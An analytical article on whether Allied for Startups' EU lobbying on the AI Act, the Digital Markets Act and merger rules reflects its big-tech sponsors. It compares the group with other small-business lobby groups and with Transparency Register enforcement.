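Allied for Startups' reply deals only with policy. The group said it supported consumer protection and that startups depend on users' trust. It wanted the new law to fit with existing ones and to treat all lawful business models alike. It also defended targeted advertising that complies with data protection law, because young companies use it to find customers and many depend on advertising revenue. Broad restrictions would hurt both the startups that buy advertising and the platforms that sell it, so this argument does little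 to separate the group's interests from those of Google or Meta.

The reply doesn't mention funding. The group may have considered it irrelevant, since the accusation it chose to reject was about what it had lobbied for. But it has never said how much its sponsors pay or what they receive in return, either in this reply or in its published answers of 2022 and 2023.

In October 2025 LobbyControl shared a post about the register forcing Allied for Startups to correct its lobbying budget, and Allied for Startups seems not to have replied publicly. It could have replied by giving the old and new figures and explaining the difference.

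## Where the two sides part: startups' interests, sponsors' influence and disclosure

Allied for Startups and its critics both claim to be protecting small firms from the cost of the AI Act. The group thought rules for general-purpose AI would hurt these firms, while Schyns thought exempting general-purpose AI from the rules would hurt them. Each was right about some startups, because companies that buy a model need different things from the law than companies that train their own.

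### Startups that buy models and startups that build them

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* makes the clearest case from small firms for covering general-purpose AI. The alliance has a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized digital firms. According to Silva, Vranken and Bank's *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, it takes no money from big tech. The two watchdogs produced that investigation with SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals.

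The alliance argued that only a handful of companies can afford to develop the most advanced models, while potentially hundreds of smaller ones build products on them. If the Act applied only to the finished product, each small firm would have to show that another company's model met the rules. The alliance expected this to be expensive at best, and at worst impossible because the firms would lack the source data and couldn't vouch for how the provider had managed risk and quality.

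The table uses the example of a startup whose hiring tool, a high-risk product, runs on a large company's model. It shows how the work would be divided between the two companies under the five articles of the Commission's proposal that the alliance cited, depending on whether those articles also applied to the model's provider.

| Requirement | If the model's provider is exempt | If the model's provider is covered |
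|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The startup assesses the whole system and has to guess at risks inside the model | The provider assesses the model, the startup assesses its use in hiring |
| Data quality (Article 10) | The startup answers for training data it can't see | The provider checks its training data, the startup checks what it added |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The startup writes all of it, with gaps where the model is | The provider documents the model and passes on what the startup needs |
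| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The startup tests the model from outside and can't repair it | The provider tests and repairs the model, the startup tests the tool |
| Quality management (Article 17) | The startup has to trust the provider's procedures | Each company answers for its own procedures |

In both cases the startup, as the tool's provider, has to put the tool through a conformity assessment, enter it in an EU database and attach the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU rules. The employer that buys the tool has to follow the startup's instructions and monitor how it works. Covering the model's provider leaves these duties in place but gives the startup the evidence it needs to fulfil them. Under an exemption, the startup could still ask for that evidence in its contract, but a company with ten employees has little leverage over Google.

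The alliance is most convincing on training data and documentation, which only the provider holds. "Impossible" is too strong for the accuracy requirement, since the startup can test whether its tool ranks applicants fairly without knowing how the model learned. The alliance also doesn't discuss the possibility that a provider with new duties might raise its prices or forbid customers to use the model for hiring. The Act as adopted gives the startup part of what the alliance wanted. The provider must give it documentation and information, but doesn't have to supply a model that already meets the high-risk requirements.

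Allied for Startups was probably right in the case of startups that train their own models and sell access to other companies. Such a startup already has the data and the documentation, so it loses nothing from an exemption. If the law covers models, the startup has to do the provider's share of the work in the table with a small staff, and for uses that its customers choose.

The group's main evidence that many startups are in that position is the survey it cited in October 2023. Liebl and Klein (2022) conducted it, as *AI Act Impact Survey*, for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. With help from national AI associations, they questioned 113 AI startups in six EU countries. They don't list Allied for Startups as a contributor. The question on general-purpose AI received 112 answers, so the 45% who said yes were about 50 companies. Liebl and Klein warn that there are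 no official figures for the number of AI startups in Europe, and that they don't know how well respondents understood the Act. About a third had not looked at it before the survey.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The questionnaire defined a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition or translation, and may be used in different contexts. A startup selling speech recognition could answer yes even if it had built its product on another company's model, and the questionnaire didn't ask who had trained the model. The 45% figure reasonably supported an objection to the 2022 drafts, which used a similarly broad definition. It is weak evidence of how many startups would have had duties under the Parliament's 2023 rules for foundation models, a narrower category.

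Allied for Startups took a number from the survey, and part of its reply to Schyns, about startups also being in scope, repeats Liebl and Klein's report word for word. But Klein also called regulating general-purpose AI "a reasonable idea", because most large models come from outside the EU, and objected mainly to how the drafts proposed to do it. The group left his comment out of its summary, *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey*.

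Two startups that did train large models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, opposed the rules in their own names. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023, according to Social Europe. Cédric O, who ran its EU relations, helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with big tech, had "successfully captured the policy-making process". "Captured" seems too strong, because the process ended with binding duties on these companies, though lighter ones than the Parliament had wanted.

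Supporters of the two companies argued that they were Europe's chance to compete. Kalley Huang, a journalist at The Information, reported that France, Germany and Italy thought the proposed restrictions would slow European developers without making AI safer. Mistral's founders kept up their opposition. In 2025, according to BeBeez, they joined the founders of Black Forest Labs and companies such as Mercedes-Benz in an appeal over the AI Act, days after dozens of other startups had asked the EU to pause enforcement. One of those startups was Lovable, which builds its coding tool on other companies' models, so opposition to the Act as a whole was not limited to firms that train their own models.

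Critics have pointed to Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, which Jacobin (2024) treated as the end of a "David-versus-Goliath story". The companies announced it in late February 2024, more than two months after Parliament and Council had agreed on the Act. They may have been talking earlier, but Mistral had an obvious reason of its own to oppose rules for its main product.

Startups therefore had interests on both sides, though if the alliance's numbers are roughly right, far more of them buy large models than train them. An association representing both groups could have asked for duties that grow with the size of the model or the company, which is roughly how the Act now handles its strictest duties. Allied for Startups asked at the end of its October 2023 statement that any approach take account of startups' finances, but it did not propose scaling the duties or say what downstream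 firms would need from their suppliers. These omissions are better grounds for criticizing the group than its agreement with Google.

### What agreement with sponsors can and can't show

A position that matches a sponsor's may reflect influence or shared interest. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, which repeats the charge of astroturfing against Allied for Startups, SOMO accepts that funded organisations in general may believe in their own analysis, but argues that companies fund them because that analysis will mostly support the companies' positions. If companies choose their allies this way, legislators have reason to doubt how many independent voices they are hearing, but this doesn't show that any organisation changed its views for money.

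Allied for Startups told SOMO that sponsors don't influence its positions. According to SOMO, the group also attributed its reliance on big tech funding to the "deep interdependence" between the growth of tech companies worldwide and American money from venture capital and big tech. This answer is plausible and franker than its earlier ones. But the interdependence it describes also gives the group a reason to avoid quarrels with its sponsors.

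Academic research supports some of the suspicion. In *Platform lobbying*, Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) studied how platform companies tried to influence the DSA and distinguished direct lobbying from indirect methods, such as funding other organisations. They note that funding can influence recipients without any instructions from the donor, since recipients may narrow their public criticism or come to depend on the money. But they also warn that watchdogs tend to write about cases where companies seem to have got their way. Smaller firms that depend on a large platform have often lobbied for rules against it.

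The last point suggests a better test of sponsors' influence than the AI Act. If sponsors have no influence, a startup network should sometimes oppose them on issues where startups and platforms want different things.

**App store fees** are the clearest example. Y Combinator, an American startup investor, told a US court in 2025 that Apple's 30% charge is often an "insurmountable barrier to entry", according to MacRumors' *Y Combinator Files Brief Supporting Epic Games* (2025). In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced new terms for apps in the EU, which it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission. The next month, France Digitale, which has a representative on Allied for Startups' Continental Council, joined app developers, publishers and consumer groups in objecting that the fees were still far too high. Allied for Startups does not seem to have published a position on app store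 fees.

On digital markets rules more generally, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in its *Open letter to support the Digital Markets Act* that a few dominant gatekeepers limit innovation and competition. With the Coalition for App Fairness (2022), which campaigns against app store terms, the alliance also criticised Apple for defying a Dutch competition ruling on dating apps.

Allied for Startups' *Position on the first review of the Digital Markets Act* is much gentler. The group did ask for fast enforcement, which could hurt its sponsors, on the grounds that startups "need timely remedies". It also asked for fewer overlaps with existing laws, continued access to data-driven advertising and protection for acquisitions. None of the paper's four main messages or six recommendations concerns app store fees or platforms that favour their own products.

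The group would answer that its members had other priorities. On the day the Commission proposed the DMA, Allied for Startups (2020) reported that it was consulting its members and that the "overwhelming feedback" so far was not to damage startups' chances of being bought. The group has not published the replies, but later events make its account credible.

Startups and big tech can share an interest in mergers because many founders and investors hope to sell, although a large company can also buy a young rival to shut it down. France Digitale (2025) argued independently that investors need to sell their shares before they can put the money into new companies, and that acquisitions are one of the main ways to do so. Allied for Startups' *Joint Letter on the Revision of EU Merger Guidelines* (2025) lists 18 other signatories, including France Digitale, the German Startup Verband and the Dutch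 Startup Association. None of the 18 is a technology company. The letter is much better evidence of support from startups than the group's 2025 statement on the code of practice, which only two startup associations signed.

On its own, Allied for Startups has gone further. In its *Position on the Revision of EU Merger Guidelines*, it asked the Commission to presume that mergers are harmless unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and to revisit the "killer acquisitions" narrative. The Commission's draft guidelines contain an "innovation shield", under which it would be unlikely to prohibit certain deals. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the shield for startup purchases is meant for buyers that are neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper. Allied for Startups objected in *The Startup Test for EU Merger Control* (2026) that this could create a "two-tier system"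 in which startups whose natural buyers are large platforms find it harder to sell.

A founder who hopes to sell to Google would agree with that objection, but one trying to compete with Google might prefer the Commission's draft. The paper offers the second founder little beyond general support for stopping "genuinely harmful mergers". So it is harder with mergers than with app store fees to tell whether Allied for Startups' position reflects its sponsors' influence or an interest that startups share with them.

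The group has backed easier switching between cloud suppliers and quick enforcement of the DMA. A group that spoke only for big tech would have little reason to request either. But it has apparently kept quiet on app store fees, where the interests of startups and sponsors conflict most. Its members may never have raised the subject, or its staff may have preferred not to upset Apple and Google. The group could help settle the matter by publishing its annual mandate.

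### Three other groups that speak for small firms

The watchdogs often mention Allied for Startups together with ACT | The App Association, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council, but the evidence against each group differs a good deal.

| Organisation | Known funding | Evidence beyond similar positions | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied for Startups | Several big tech sponsors, amounts unknown | None public | Sponsors don't influence positions |
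| ACT | More than half from Apple | Former employees' accounts of Apple's role; court interventions for Apple | Claims that sponsors have input are "false and misleading" |
| Connected Commerce Council | Google, for its EU work | A lobbying firm ran it; most small firms that journalists contacted did not remember signing its letter | It discloses its partnership with Google |
| SME Connect | Amazon, Google and Meta are among its members | None comparable | It has no coordinated positions on legislation |

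ACT is the best-documented case. According to SOMO, four former employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant role in shaping ACT's policies. ACT disputes the article and alleges that someone paid a former employee to make false accusations. Its public record is harder to dispute. In 2022 ACT, an association of app developers, intervened on Apple's side in a Paris court case about the terms Apple imposed on French app developers, according to Silva and colleagues. The French economy ministry described ACT as "clouded in opacity", and the court fined Apple €1 million. ACT (2024) also called app stores the easiest way for small businesses to reach consumers, which is hard to reconcile with Y Combinator's complaint.

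The Connected Commerce Council raised a different problem when it sent MEPs a letter with voting recommendations in the names of small firms just before important votes on the DMA. If the firms didn't know they had signed, the support was not real, whatever they might have thought of the policy. Nobody has reported anything like this about Allied for Startups, whose member associations sign letters under their own names.

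SME Connect is harder to classify. In *MEP-led lobby organisations*, an article for Transparency International EU, Schmoland (2025) notes that SME Connect shares an address with SME Europe, a lobby group with four sitting MEPs in its governing structure. She contrasts SME Connect's claim that it has no coordinated positions with its events, which deal with specific EU policies. An organisation can influence a debate by choosing the speakers, but critics then have no position paper to compare with the sponsors' views.

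Like ACT, Allied for Startups takes big tech's money, but it doesn't resemble ACT or the Connected Commerce Council in the more damaging respects. Having several sponsors may also protect it from their influence, since they don't always agree and it may not depend on any one of them, but this is a guess without knowing how much each one pays.

### A sponsor list that lawmakers have to look for

Allied for Startups has published its sponsors' names, but a lawmaker reading one of its papers may not know them. Its June 2026 merger paper argues about how the Commission should treat acquisitions by gatekeepers. Each of the seven pages includes the group's address and Transparency Register number, but the paper does not mention that gatekeepers sponsor the group. The group's register entry does not have to name them either. A sentence on the first page disclosing the sponsorship would solve the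 problem.

When the Commission held workshops in March 2024 on whether gatekeepers were complying with the DMA, it asked everyone who registered to state any affiliation with the gatekeepers. Silva and colleagues reported that Allied for Startups was among the associations that had not done so. They later learned that the Commission's data had left out most participants' answers, and added a correction saying that many registrants had disclosed their links after all. CCIA showed them documents proving that it had. The article still lists Allied for Startups among those that had not, but after the correction that claim is not safe to rely on.

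Asking a question at registration gives officials the answers at the right moment, but this helps only if somebody uses them. Commission officials told Silva and colleagues that they had mostly taken the answers at face value because they lacked time.

The Transparency Register's secretariat has been more active on other matters. After watchdogs complained about 28 entries, it corrected or removed most of them, and the remaining four organisations confirmed their figures, according to The Brussels Times. Campaigners put the total changes at about €47.7 million, but only €2.45 million came from organisations that had declared too little. Most of the rest came from organisations that had declared too much or should not have been in the register. Companies that had to add hundreds of thousands of euros paid no penalty. The correction to Allied for Startups' own budget in 2025 fits this pattern.

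In June 2026 the secretariat went further and suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank whose income all comes from a Hungarian foundation. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained 16 months earlier that the think tank was using a category for new organisations to avoid financial disclosure. Brussels Signal (2026), whose report is sympathetic to the think tank, says the secretariat instead based its final decision on the principle that related organisations should share one entry. MCC Brussels says that it will appeal, that it is independent of its Hungarian parent, and that the secretariat applies the principle inconsistently.

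The secretariat can evidently act on an organisation's tie to its funder. But MCC Brussels has a parent with the same name, while Allied for Startups has several sponsors and more than 40 member associations. Its critics would have to persuade the secretariat that the group misleads officials about whom it represents, which is a different issue from a wrong budget figure or a duplicate entry.
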